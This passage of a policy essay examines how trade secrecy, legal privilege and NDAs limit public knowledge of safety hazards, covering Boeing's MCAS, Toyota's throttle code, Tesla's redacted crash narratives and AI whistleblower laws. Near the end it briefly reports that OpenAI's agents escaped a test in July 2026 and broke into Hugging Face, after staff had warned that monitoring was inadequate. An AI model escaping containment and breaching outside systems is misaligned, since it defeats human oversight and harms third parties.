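Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. But the findings rest largely on Boeing's emails and test records, and they are damaging even without the staff's commentary. The committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with its request to change the manual. Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot who sent that request, later stood trial on charges of deceiving the FAA about the flight control system. A jury acquitted him in March 2022, according to an FAA chronology.

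The committee attributed Boeing's silence to concerns about cost, schedule and training. According to the minutes of a 2013 meeting, if Boeing presented MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". The company had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required pilots of the older 737 to train in a simulator. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

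Protecting trade secrets would have made little sense as a reason not to tell pilots about MCAS, because Airbus could hardly have copied the software from a flight manual paragraph on its existence and how to switch it off.

The FAA had another reason for not naming MCAS after the Lion Air crash. Its emergency directive of 7 November 2018 told pilots how to respond to the failure, but an official had removed the name from the draft. The agency later explained that an unfamiliar name might confuse crews and tempt them to troubleshoot MCAS instead of following the existing emergency procedure. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that pilots needed to understand how MCAS worked to recognise its failure quickly. Boeing described the software to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for information, but the Ethiopian crash still happened four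 months later.

Voluntary reporting failed too. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised what was happening, and the crew saved the aircraft by using switches that cut power to the motor pushing the nose down. After landing, the captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but not that the crew had cut the power, so the next crew lacked the most useful fact. A better log entry might have helped them, but the captain could not have reported an MCAS malfunction because Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

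### The documents behind the return to service

Proprietary claims became important when Boeing tried to get the 737 MAX flying again. In a letter of 1 October 2020, DeFazio and Larsen (2020), the congressmen who had led the House investigation, urged the FAA to publish its safety assessments, key test data and assumptions about pilot response times, the kinds of evidence that had proved wrong the first time. The day before, the FAA's administrator had said that much of the requested data was proprietary. The Nation Thailand's *House members call on FAA to 'fully reveal the data'* (2020) reported that Boeing would not say whether it would waive such a claim.

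The passengers' group Flyers Rights sued for the documents and lost. In *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. FAA*, Judge Tatel (2023) found Boeing's and the FAA's promises of openness too general. He also relied on an FAA order that forbids staff to release design and test data without the applicant's written permission.

Flyers Rights made three other arguments:

- The FAA had written some of the documents itself, so it had not obtained them from Boeing. Tatel replied that the agency's comments would still reveal Boeing's information.
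- Boeing's methods of showing compliance had become a kind of secret law. Tatel found that they applied only to the 737 MAX and bound nobody else.
- The FAA could have released more by separating the technical details from the rest. An FAA official had sworn that further editing would leave only meaningless fragments, and the group had no evidence to the contrary.

The lower court had also rejected the argument that the public needed the documents. FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions issued Sept. 16, 2021* (2021) notes that the judge considered their importance irrelevant under Exemption 4. Proving that lives depend on a document therefore does not help a requester overcome the exemption.

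The FAA published a summary of its review, and the public could read plain-language descriptions of the safety analyses. According to the Department of Justice's *Flyers Rts. Educ. Fund, Inc. v. FAA* (2021), the agency withheld the analyses themselves because they revealed how Boeing had designed its flight control software. Some of that material was probably valuable to competitors. But outside engineers wanted to check whether the FAA's conclusion was right, and a summary only states it. Six aviation safety experts supported the appeal by FlyersRights.org, whose president, Paul Hudson, complained in *FlyersRights.org Files Boeing 737 MAX Freedom of Information Act Lawsuit Reply Brief* (2023) that independent experts still could not assess the aircraft.

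Tatel's reading of Exemption 4 is hard to fault after the Supreme Court's 2019 decision, but the result is bad for safety. Pilots get confidentiality because they would otherwise stay silent, whereas Boeing had to satisfy the FAA to get the aircraft back into service. The public lost access to the evidence and got no additional reports in return. Congress could require manufacturers to prepare a public version of each safety assessment when they apply for certification. It would state the assumed failures, the pilot response times and the test results, and leave out the code and design details.

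People can also challenge an agency's decision instead of requesting the documents behind it. DeFazio and Larsen pointed to a 2017 case in which Flyers Rights had asked the FAA to regulate the size of airline seats because cramped passengers might not evacuate in time. The agency refused, relying on tests it would not release. The D.C. Circuit objected that the FAA had not given a reasoned explanation for withholding the tests entirely, and had not offered them under seal or in redacted form. Such a challenge can force an agency to show a court its evidence, but only when someone has the right and the money to bring it.

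### Whether confidential reporting makes flying safer

The number of reports can't settle this question, because both a rise and a fall can be interpreted as good news about safety. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'* reports that NASA welcomed a surge in 2023 as a good sign. When reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, the foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggested that safety might be improving, but acknowledged that people might be reporting less.

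Accident rates are not much better as evidence of whether confidential reporting prevents accidents. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but engines, training, navigation and collision warnings have all improved, and no similar country without confidential reporting offers a clean comparison. NASA itself calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

The best evidence that ASRS is useful comes from the changes it has led to. It has issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports, and some resulted in corrections. In 2023, for example, the FAA found that two of its charts gave different directions for a holding pattern and arranged to correct them. NASA also says the system contributed considerably to the 1981 rule that restricts non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight. NASA has an interest in a favourable account, but the Los Angeles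 airport and the FAA confirmed their own corrections. It is reasonable to conclude that the system finds real hazards, but this evidence doesn't show how many lives it saves.

The reports are also a biased sample. People who fear a penalty have the strongest reason to file, and hazards that nobody notices go unreported. Researchers can use the reports to discover that a problem exists, but should not use them to estimate how common it is.

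### Whether companies deserve the same protection

The more serious objection is that rules meant to protect employees who fear punishment now protect their employers as well. FAA rules generally bar the agency from using FOQA data to punish pilots or the airline unless the data reveal a crime or a deliberate act. Section 44735 also keeps the data from the public, so an airline could know that its crews make far more unstable approaches than its rivals' crews do, and passengers would have no way to find out.

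Airlines reasonably argue that if journalists could rank them by the number of problems they recorded, the airline that looked hardest for problems would rank worst, and the others would learn to look less hard. This argument is convincing for raw reports and for recordings that an airline collects by choice. It is much less convincing once an airline or manufacturer has confirmed a hazard and decided not to fix it, because the public then has a stronger claim to know.

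De-identification also works better for pilots than for companies. NASA can remove a pilot's name and still publish nearly everything that matters about the event, because thousands of other pilots could have written the same report. But if a report describes flight control software that only one manufacturer uses, readers can identify the company even without its name. Regulators would face the same difficulty with AI developers, since only a few companies train the most capable models.

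Critics add that secrecy can protect the regulator. Fierce Sensors' *How Boeing secrets in two deadly 737 MAX crashes are shielding FAA* reports the accusation that Boeing's secrets were hiding the FAA's "incompetence". The House committee had found that FAA managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. In a draft internal survey, 34 per cent of the FAA employees who responded cited fear of retribution as one reason colleagues don't report safety problems. An agency with that record has its own reasons to want the file kept from outsiders, so a company's confidentiality claim under Exemption 4 can serve the agency's interests as well as the company's.

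## Closed code and redacted incident records in software and vehicles

A pilot could not have found MCAS by inspecting the aircraft, because it was software. Engineers write programs as source code, which people can read, but companies usually sell only the machine code, which is very hard to follow. Source code easily qualifies as a trade secret, since a rival who had it could copy much of the product, but keeping it secret also hides its mistakes.

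Trade secret law generally allows outsiders to work backwards from the machine code, but software licences often forbid it, and copyright law may too. Since 1998 US law has prohibited breaking digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, including programs. A temporary exemption, which the Librarian of Congress reconsiders every three years, has let researchers break such locks for good-faith security testing since 2016. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend a similar exemption for research on AI models, largely because the obstacles researchers described came from the companies' control of their own platforms and not from digital locks.

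Outsiders can sometimes find a hazard without seeing the code. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of Volkswagen's diesel cars and found that they polluted far more on the road than in official tests. The researchers could not show from these measurements that Volkswagen had written software to detect the tests, which the company admitted in 2015.

The maker may also hold the best record of an accident. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla partly liable for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system and ordered it to pay more than $200 million. According to Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025), Tesla had tried to hide crash data from the court. An expert for the plaintiffs eventually recovered a copy from the car's computer.

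### The car immobiliser paper

An immobiliser prevents a car from starting unless it recognises the chip in the key. Volkswagen and several other manufacturers used a chip called Megamos Crypto, whose algorithm was secret. Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and two colleagues in the Netherlands worked out the algorithm from a locksmith's program that was available online. They found serious weaknesses and planned to present them at a conference in August 2013.

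The researchers first gave a private warning, though accounts differ about whom they warned. York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al* says they warned Volkswagen. A motor law blog's *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013) says they approached the owner of the confidential information but not Volkswagen. The second account fits the researchers' own statement that they told the chip's manufacturer in late 2012. Volkswagen asked them to leave out the algorithm, and when they refused, it went to the High Court of England and Wales.

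Mr Justice Birss granted an interim injunction, an order that applies until trial, on 25 June 2013. He thought that whoever wrote the locksmith's program had probably obtained the algorithm improperly, and that the researchers should have realised this. Volkswagen would have had a much weaker case if the researchers had worked out the algorithm by examining the chip itself. Birss recognised the value of academic freedom but weighed it against "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars".

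The case never reached a full trial. The parties negotiated, and the paper came out in August 2015 with one sentence removed. The paper showed that an attacker with enough computing power could work out a key's secret code after eavesdropping on two exchanges between the key and the car. Some manufacturers had chosen such weak codes that an ordinary laptop could find them in minutes.

Volkswagen sued over confidential information, but its most persuasive argument was that thieves could use the paper. A short delay might have given manufacturers time to improve new cars. If removing one sentence was enough in 2015, though, a narrower edit might have been enough in 2013. Meanwhile, owners had no full explanation of the weakness, and anyone with the locksmith's program could still study the algorithm.

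### Toyota's throttle software

A court can also make a company show its code to an opponent without making the code public. In 2007 a 2005 Toyota Camry crashed in Oklahoma, injuring its driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota's lawyer suggested that Bookout had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake. The plaintiffs blamed the software that controlled the engine's throttle. Koopman (2014), a software safety researcher who testified for them, points to 150 feet of skid marks as a sign that the throttle was open while Bookout braked.

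The plaintiffs' other software expert, Michael Barr, had already examined Toyota's code for related lawsuits. He read the source code for models from about 2002 to 2010 in a secure room in Maryland, under confidentiality agreements. He led a team of seven engineers and wrote a report of more than 800 pages, according to his account in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013).

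Barr, in *Firmware Forensics*, explains that companies strongly resist handing over source code, but that the parties usually agree, or a judge orders, that named experts may read it in a locked room. The computer they use often has no network connection or printer. Barr adds that a company's own list of known faults may be more useful than the code. The list would also usually reveal less to a competitor about how to build the product, so a court or regulator looking for hazards could sensibly ask for it first.

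*Bookout v. Toyota* was one of several hundred cases about sudden acceleration in Toyotas. Yoshida (2013) reported in *Toyota Case* that it was the first in which a jury heard extensive expert testimony about the source code. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a vehicle safety consultancy, Barr told the jury that the driver could lose control of the throttle while many of the failsafes were disabled. He also read out a 2007 document in which a Toyota programmer called the engine control program "spaghetti-like". NASA engineers had reviewed parts of the code for the US vehicle safety regulator and reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic cause for such accidents. The jury found Toyota liable in October 2013 and awarded $3 million in compensation. The parties settled before the jury could add punitive damages.

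The jury's verdict is still disputed. The experts showed that the software could fail dangerously, but they did not show that it had failed in Bookout's car. In a federal case about another Camry, the judge excluded an expert's testimony about a "full-throttle bug" because the expert could have tested the theory but had not, as Midpage's *In re Toyota Motor Corp* (2013) explains. A software engineer who later studied the Bookout trial materials argued that the jury had reached the wrong conclusion. The code is still confidential, so other engineers can't read it to settle the matter. The secure room protected Toyota's secrets and gave the jury evidence it would otherwise have lacked, but it left other Camry owners with testimony that nobody outside the litigation could check.

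### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Security researchers used to face an unpleasant choice when they found a flaw. If they told only the maker, it might do nothing, but if they told everyone, criminals could use the flaw before a fix existed. Many researchers and software companies now follow a procedure called coordinated vulnerability disclosure:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately, with enough detail for the company to reproduce it.
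2. The researcher sets a deadline for publication or agrees one with the company. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days.
3. The company writes a fix and sends it to users.
4. The company and the researcher publish a description of the flaw, usually with an entry in a public catalogue so that users can tell whether it affects them.

This eased the conflict with trade secrecy because a useful warning rarely needs to include source code. For example, users might learn from a notice that anyone who sends an overlong file name to version 4.1 of a program can take over the computer running it, and that version 4.2 fixes the problem. They then know to upgrade, while competitors learn almost nothing about how the program works.

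A company can ask for time to write a fix, but the deadline prevents it from postponing publication forever, which it might otherwise do to avoid embarrassment. Many companies have promised not to sue researchers who follow their rules. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research.

The procedure doesn't ensure that users install the fix, and attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find out what changed. It also works much better for software that a company can update over the internet than for a chip inside millions of car keys. Garcia and his colleagues had given the chip's manufacturer about nine months, which is generous for an app but far too little to replace all those keys. They also considered the algorithm essential to explaining the attack, which made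 it harder than most to describe without revealing a secret.

### Crash reports without the story

Outside researchers can look for security flaws themselves, but they depend on manufacturers to learn whether a car's software was driving when it crashed. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, ordered companies to report certain crashes. The order covers automated driving systems, which can do all of the driving in at least some circumstances, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers, brakes and accelerates but requires the driver to stay attentive. Tesla's robotaxis are in the first group, and Autopilot in its customers' cars is in the second.

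The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. A company has five days to report a crash if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended, and the crash:

- killed someone or sent someone to hospital for treatment
- involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user being struck
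- set off an air bag

A crash in which a vehicle needs towing must also be reported if an automated driving system was engaged. Before 2025, the same rule applied to driver assistance systems, and Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* called its removal for those systems the most notable change. A drop in reported crashes after the change therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that cars had become safer.

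NHTSA publishes the reports and told companies in advance that it would not keep most of the information confidential. It cited the Supreme Court's 2019 decision about grocery stores, under which such a warning makes a later claim of confidentiality much harder. But it let companies claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the driving system, whether the vehicle was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. To redact a narrative, a company must bracket the specific words it considers confidential and send NHTSA its reasons. NHTSA says such claims should be "narrowly tailored".

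*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla redacted the narrative in 99.9 per cent of its driver-assistance reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted practically none. Tesla files about 85 per cent of the industry's driver-assistance reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes so far, so the public can't read the narratives for most of the crashes in the database.

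Tesla's large share doesn't prove that its system is more dangerous. Lambert, who edits a news site about electric cars, believes Tesla drivers cover more miles with driver assistance than drivers of any other make. Tesla may also hear about more of its crashes. Consumer Reports (2026) pointed out that a company has to report a crash only once it has notice of it, and that Ford's cars did not send the company crash data. Ford learnt of one fatal crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of another after a month, when federal investigators called. This gap in reporting has nothing to do with trade secrets. Consumer Reports proposed requiring companies that can monitor their vehicles to identify crashes.

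The missing narratives matter most when somebody has died. The public can still see the place, month and time of a crash, which Lambert has used to match reports to accidents in the local news. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) counted 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, including four fatal ones that the public had never connected to the system. In *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, Popa (2026) reported two other fatal crashes in which a Tesla was standing still in a live traffic lane with driver assistance engaged, and Tesla redacted the reasons. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) described further cases in November. These reports show that the system was engaged at some point shortly before or during the crash, not that it caused the deaths. The narratives might help readers tell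 whether it did.

### The Washington Post's lawsuit

*The Washington Post* sued NHTSA for the redacted information under the Freedom of Information Act. Tesla argued that rivals could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, according to The Drive's *Elon Musk's Tesla cries competitive harm over self-driving crash data disclosure*. ArenaEV's *Tesla fights to keep crash info secret, cites competition, not just embarrassment* adds that Tesla feared rivals could track how quickly its systems were improving. The *Post* answered that drivers can already see the version in their own cars.

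Tesla's argument for secrecy is plausible for software version numbers, because a rival who could link thousands of crashes to specific versions would learn which updates had worked. Safety researchers want the version numbers for the same reason. The argument is weaker for a basic description of the collision.

On 25 March 2026 a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., ruled mostly for Tesla, as FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) explains.

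| Information | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Tesla's version data | NHTSA may withhold it |
| Tesla's narratives | NHTSA may withhold them |
| Whether a Tesla was within its intended driving conditions | Unresolved, because the parties still disputed whether disclosure would cause harm |
| Information from other manufacturers | NHTSA had not justified its redactions |

The judge asked how Tesla customarily treated the information, so it did not matter that other carmakers published theirs. It also did not matter that each driver could see some of the data for one car, because the government held the data for all of them. The judge required evidence of real harm to Tesla's business, and accepted Tesla's evidence for the versions and narratives. NHTSA had also "routinely" granted Tesla's requests for confidentiality, and the judge found that Tesla had reasonably relied on this.

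About two months later Tesla removed the redactions from all 17 of its robotaxi crash narratives. It had been the only operator of automated driving systems to redact every narrative. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* shows that most of the narratives revealed little about the technology. In six of the crashes, another road user ran into a stationary Tesla. In two, a remote operator took over a stuck car and drove it into a fence or a construction barricade. In others, the automated system itself hit a metal chain, a trailer hitch and an electrical pole, among other things.

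A competitor might learn from the published narratives that Tesla's system has trouble with small obstacles, but not how to build a better one. The remote operators' crashes were embarrassing, but several of the other accounts helped Tesla by showing that its car was not at fault. Publication could also weaken Tesla's position in future cases, because the company can no longer claim that it always keeps such narratives private. Tesla could reply that robotaxi reports differ from the driver-assistance reports it still redacts.

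NHTSA could solve much of the problem by no longer letting companies claim narratives as confidential and announcing the change before the next reports arrive. It could give companies a separate box for technical details that deserve protection. Incident reports about AI models could use the same division. However, when NHTSA sought approval in 2026 to continue the programme for three years, it planned to keep publishing the data with companies' redactions, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*. The agency said it would review confidentiality claims for possible later release. It also expected the 2025 changes and other simplifications to cut companies' reporting time from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

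### Lawyers and breach investigations

After criminals break into a company's network, the company usually hires a forensic firm to find out how they did it. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others to explain why so few of the findings are disclosed.

After a data breach, a company's lawyers often hire the forensic firm that investigates it. They can then argue that the firm's report is part of their legal advice or their preparation for a lawsuit, so the company doesn't have to give it to customers who sue. Courts sometimes reject this argument. In 2020 a judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report on a breach, partly because the forensic firm would have done similar work under an existing contract. The bank had also shared the report with regulators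 and dozens of employees.

Lawyers have responded by keeping damaging material out of documents. Schwarcz and his colleagues found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, restricted who inside the company could see the findings, and sometimes asked for no written report at all. As a result, the employees repairing the network might not learn exactly what had gone wrong. Insurers had trouble finding out which defences worked, and other companies couldn't learn from the breach. Interviews are good evidence of what lawyers do and why, but not of how many breaches result.

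When a company's investigators don't write down their analysis of a data breach, the reason has more to do with lawsuits than with trade secrecy. A rival gains almost nothing from learning that the company left a server unprotected, but a customer whose data was stolen could use that fact in court. The loss of information can also be worse than when a company claims a trade secret. The regulator can still read the full version of a redacted crash report, but nobody can later order a company to disclose an analysis that its investigators never wrote.

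Schwarcz and his colleagues want the law to protect breach investigations whether or not a lawyer is involved, so that companies have less reason to avoid keeping written records. Legal shields for sharing information about cyber threats have a similar aim. Such protection could deprive victims of the evidence they need to sue. For air crashes, US law addresses this problem by barring the NTSB's conclusions from damages trials while letting plaintiffs use the facts its investigators collect. A similar rule for data breaches could require companies to record how the attackers got in and what they took, and protect only the investigators' opinions and recommendations from use in court.

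## Non-disclosure agreements and the protection of whistleblowers

When a company's lawyers keep a finding out of written reports, the people who made it can still tell others. To prevent this, companies have many employees sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a promise not to reveal the employer's confidential information. Some employees sign further promises when they leave. A whistleblower is a worker who reports a danger or wrongdoing to a manager, an authority or the public.

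### What a contract adds to trade secret law

An NDA covers whatever the contract defines as confidential, which may include nearly everything an employee learns at work, not just trade secrets. If an employee reveals that a heater catches fire, the company only has to show that the employee broke the agreement, not that a rival could use the information. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even when it is based on public facts.

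Courts can refuse to enforce a contract that harms the public, for example by concealing a crime. But an employee doesn't find out whether a judge will do so until the company has sued, and by then the legal fees may be ruinous. A company can therefore silence an employee by threatening to sue, even if it would probably lose.

Jeffrey Wigand was head of research at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson until it fired him in 1993. He had signed confidentiality agreements, and the company had made him accept a stricter one by suing him and suspending his severance benefits. In 1995 he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that executives knew nicotine was addictive and that the company had kept using an additive linked to cancer in animals. CBS held the interview back because its lawyers feared a suit for inducing him to break his contract, a claim to which truth is not a defence, as it is to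 libel. CBS broadcast the interview in February 1996, after *The Wall Street Journal* published his testimony in a Mississippi lawsuit. An additive can be a real trade secret, but knowing what executives believed about addiction would not have helped a competitor make a better cigarette.

Tyler Shultz worked for less than a year at Theranos, a blood-testing start-up, and saw its machines fail quality checks. He complained to its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and alerted New York's health department under a false name. After he spoke to a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, the company's lawyers accused him of leaking trade secrets and pressed him to sign statements. He refused. Theranos never sued him, but he and his parents spent more than $400,000 on lawyers. In 2022, a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

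Employees can also misunderstand what their confidentiality agreements forbid. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an AI worker who thought that reporting to the government "would have breached the confidentiality agreements I'd signed". This belief was probably wrong for reports of a suspected crime, but a worker who holds it will still stay silent.

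### General protections in the United States and Europe

Four laws limit what companies can do to whistleblowers in any industry.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may disclose | To whom | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act immunity (US, 2016) | Any individual | Trade secrets, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law | Officials or a lawyer, in confidence, or a court, under seal | A defence to trade secret claims |
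| Rule 21F-17 (US, 2011) | Any individual | Possible violations of securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The SEC can penalise a company that obstructs the report |
| Trade Secrets Directive, Article 5 (EU, 2016) | Anyone facing a trade secret claim | Secrets that reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, to protect the general public interest | No fixed list | The court must dismiss the claim |
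| Whistleblower Directive (EU, 2019) | Workers, including contractors, trainees and former staff | Breaches of EU law in listed fields | The employer or an authority, and sometimes the public | A ban on retaliation, and immunity for the disclosure |

The American immunity, set out in GovInfo's *Exceptions to prohibitions*, removes liability "under any Federal or State trade secret law" but does not mention contracts, so an employer could still sue over the NDA. The employee would then have to argue that enforcing it would harm the public. The U.S. Code also requires a "suspected violation of law", so the immunity does not cover dangers that no law forbids, and it does not stop an employer from firing the whistleblower.

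Whistleblowers may also have to prove that they qualify for the immunity. In 2016 a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss an insurer's suit against an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer, because the court did not yet have the facts needed to establish the immunity. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality contracts, but according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833*, those that leave it out lose only the right to extra damages and legal fees from the employee concerned.

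Rule 21F-17 bars companies from impeding reports to the SEC, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can penalise a company for the wording of an agreement alone. In its first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 although the SEC knew of nobody its confidentiality form had stopped from reporting. The SEC has also penalised privately held companies, so the rule can apply to AI developers whose shares are not listed. But the rule covers reports of a safety problem only if the problem involves a possible breach of securities law, usually because the company misled investors. Wilson and colleagues point out that employees of a company that made no public safety commitments would have little to report.

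European law protects a wider range of disclosures. "Misconduct" in Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive can include legal behaviour, and the whistleblower may tell a journalist, but a judge decides whether the defence applies only after the disclosure. The Whistleblower Directive is more predictable. A worker may report internally or go straight to an authority, and may go public if the authority does not act within the time limit, normally three months, or if the danger to the public is imminent or manifest. A worker who meets these conditions may also disclose trade secrets where necessary to reveal the breach. The employer cannot make the worker sign these rights away.

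### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he stood to lose nearly $2 million in vested equity, a stake in the company that he had already earned. OpenAI could threaten to withhold the equity, so it didn't need to threaten a lawsuit. Other confidentiality terms already covered trade secrets, so the agreement's extra effect was to stop former staff from criticising the company.

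After journalists reported the terms in May, OpenAI said it would not take back vested equity and released most former staff from the clause. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower law covered only illegal acts. They asked companies to set up anonymous channels for raising concerns with their boards, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. The signatories accepted that trade secrets should stay protected.

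In July OpenAI employees complained to the SEC under Rule 21F-17. They alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive whistleblower rewards created by Congress. The complaint was still unresolved in June 2025, when Wilson and colleagues described it. By then OpenAI had said it did not prohibit reports to law enforcement agencies. Wilson and colleagues found it unclear whether this meant the company would not retaliate, and the statement did not appear to cover reports to Congress.

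### Whistleblower rules for AI companies

SB 53, the frontier AI law that California enacted in September 2025, has a whistleblower section as well as publishing and reporting requirements. New York and Illinois have general whistleblower laws that AI workers can use. A federal bill would go further than SB 53 in most respects.

| Law or bill | Whom it protects | What they may disclose | To whom | Remedy |
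|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act's rules for developers | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues who can investigate | Court orders, legal fees and existing remedies |
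| New York, general law | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay and sometimes punitive damages |
| Illinois, general law | Employees | The same, and dangers to employees | Supervisors and government agencies | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |
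| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not enacted) | Employees, and contractors in the 2026 version | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | The employer and the federal government, including Congress | Reinstatement and back pay |

SB 53's whistleblower protections exclude most of a developer's workforce. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. A programmer who happens to find a dangerous result may not qualify, although people outside the safety team can notice problems the team has missed. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), the law also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports.

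Sayidali and colleagues object that SB 53 protects safety warnings only if the danger is catastrophic, meaning that it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. This is a fair criticism of how the law treats reports of danger, but it also protects covered employees who report violations, such as a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone is in danger.

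Since November 2025, workers have also been able to use an encrypted channel to report anonymously to the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models. The Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act only since 2 August 2026, so people who reported earlier could not count on its protection for every kind of breach. An engineer in San Francisco can also use the channel, but would struggle to enforce European employment rights against an American employer.

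The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act has support from both parties but has made little progress. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with five co-sponsors, MeriTalk reported. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would ban retaliation against people who report "AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations". A coalition of 22 groups urged the responsible committee to back the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* from Grassley's office. As of June 2026, the bill had not advanced since its referral to that committee, according to WTFVote's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

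That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for such laws, considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. A draft House bill, the Great American AI Act, would also apply state-style protections nationwide, according to *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers thought the bill unlikely to pass.

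Even a broad whistleblower law does little to help workers if their complaints take years to resolve. Aviation workers have had federal protection since 2000, but the Labor Department took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower. He died three years later with his case unresolved. Wilson and colleagues recommend letting AI workers take their complaints to federal court if the department has not decided them within 180 days.

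### What AI workers did in 2026

The best-known disclosures of 2026 mostly bypassed the protected channels. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who spoke to Axios, although US whistleblower laws give little protection to employees who talk to the press. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, agreed to testify at a New York City Council hearing, according to *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026). The council's speaker had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward.

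California's attorney general or the AI Office may have received reports that the public does not know about. California's first annual summary of such reports is not due until 2027.

Internal warnings do not always work. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI in October about two employees who had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The letter relied on a newspaper report and doesn't show whether the employees used the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires.

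The same letter asked why OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October. OpenAI had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni recalls being told that he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations"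 (Koch, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, 2026).

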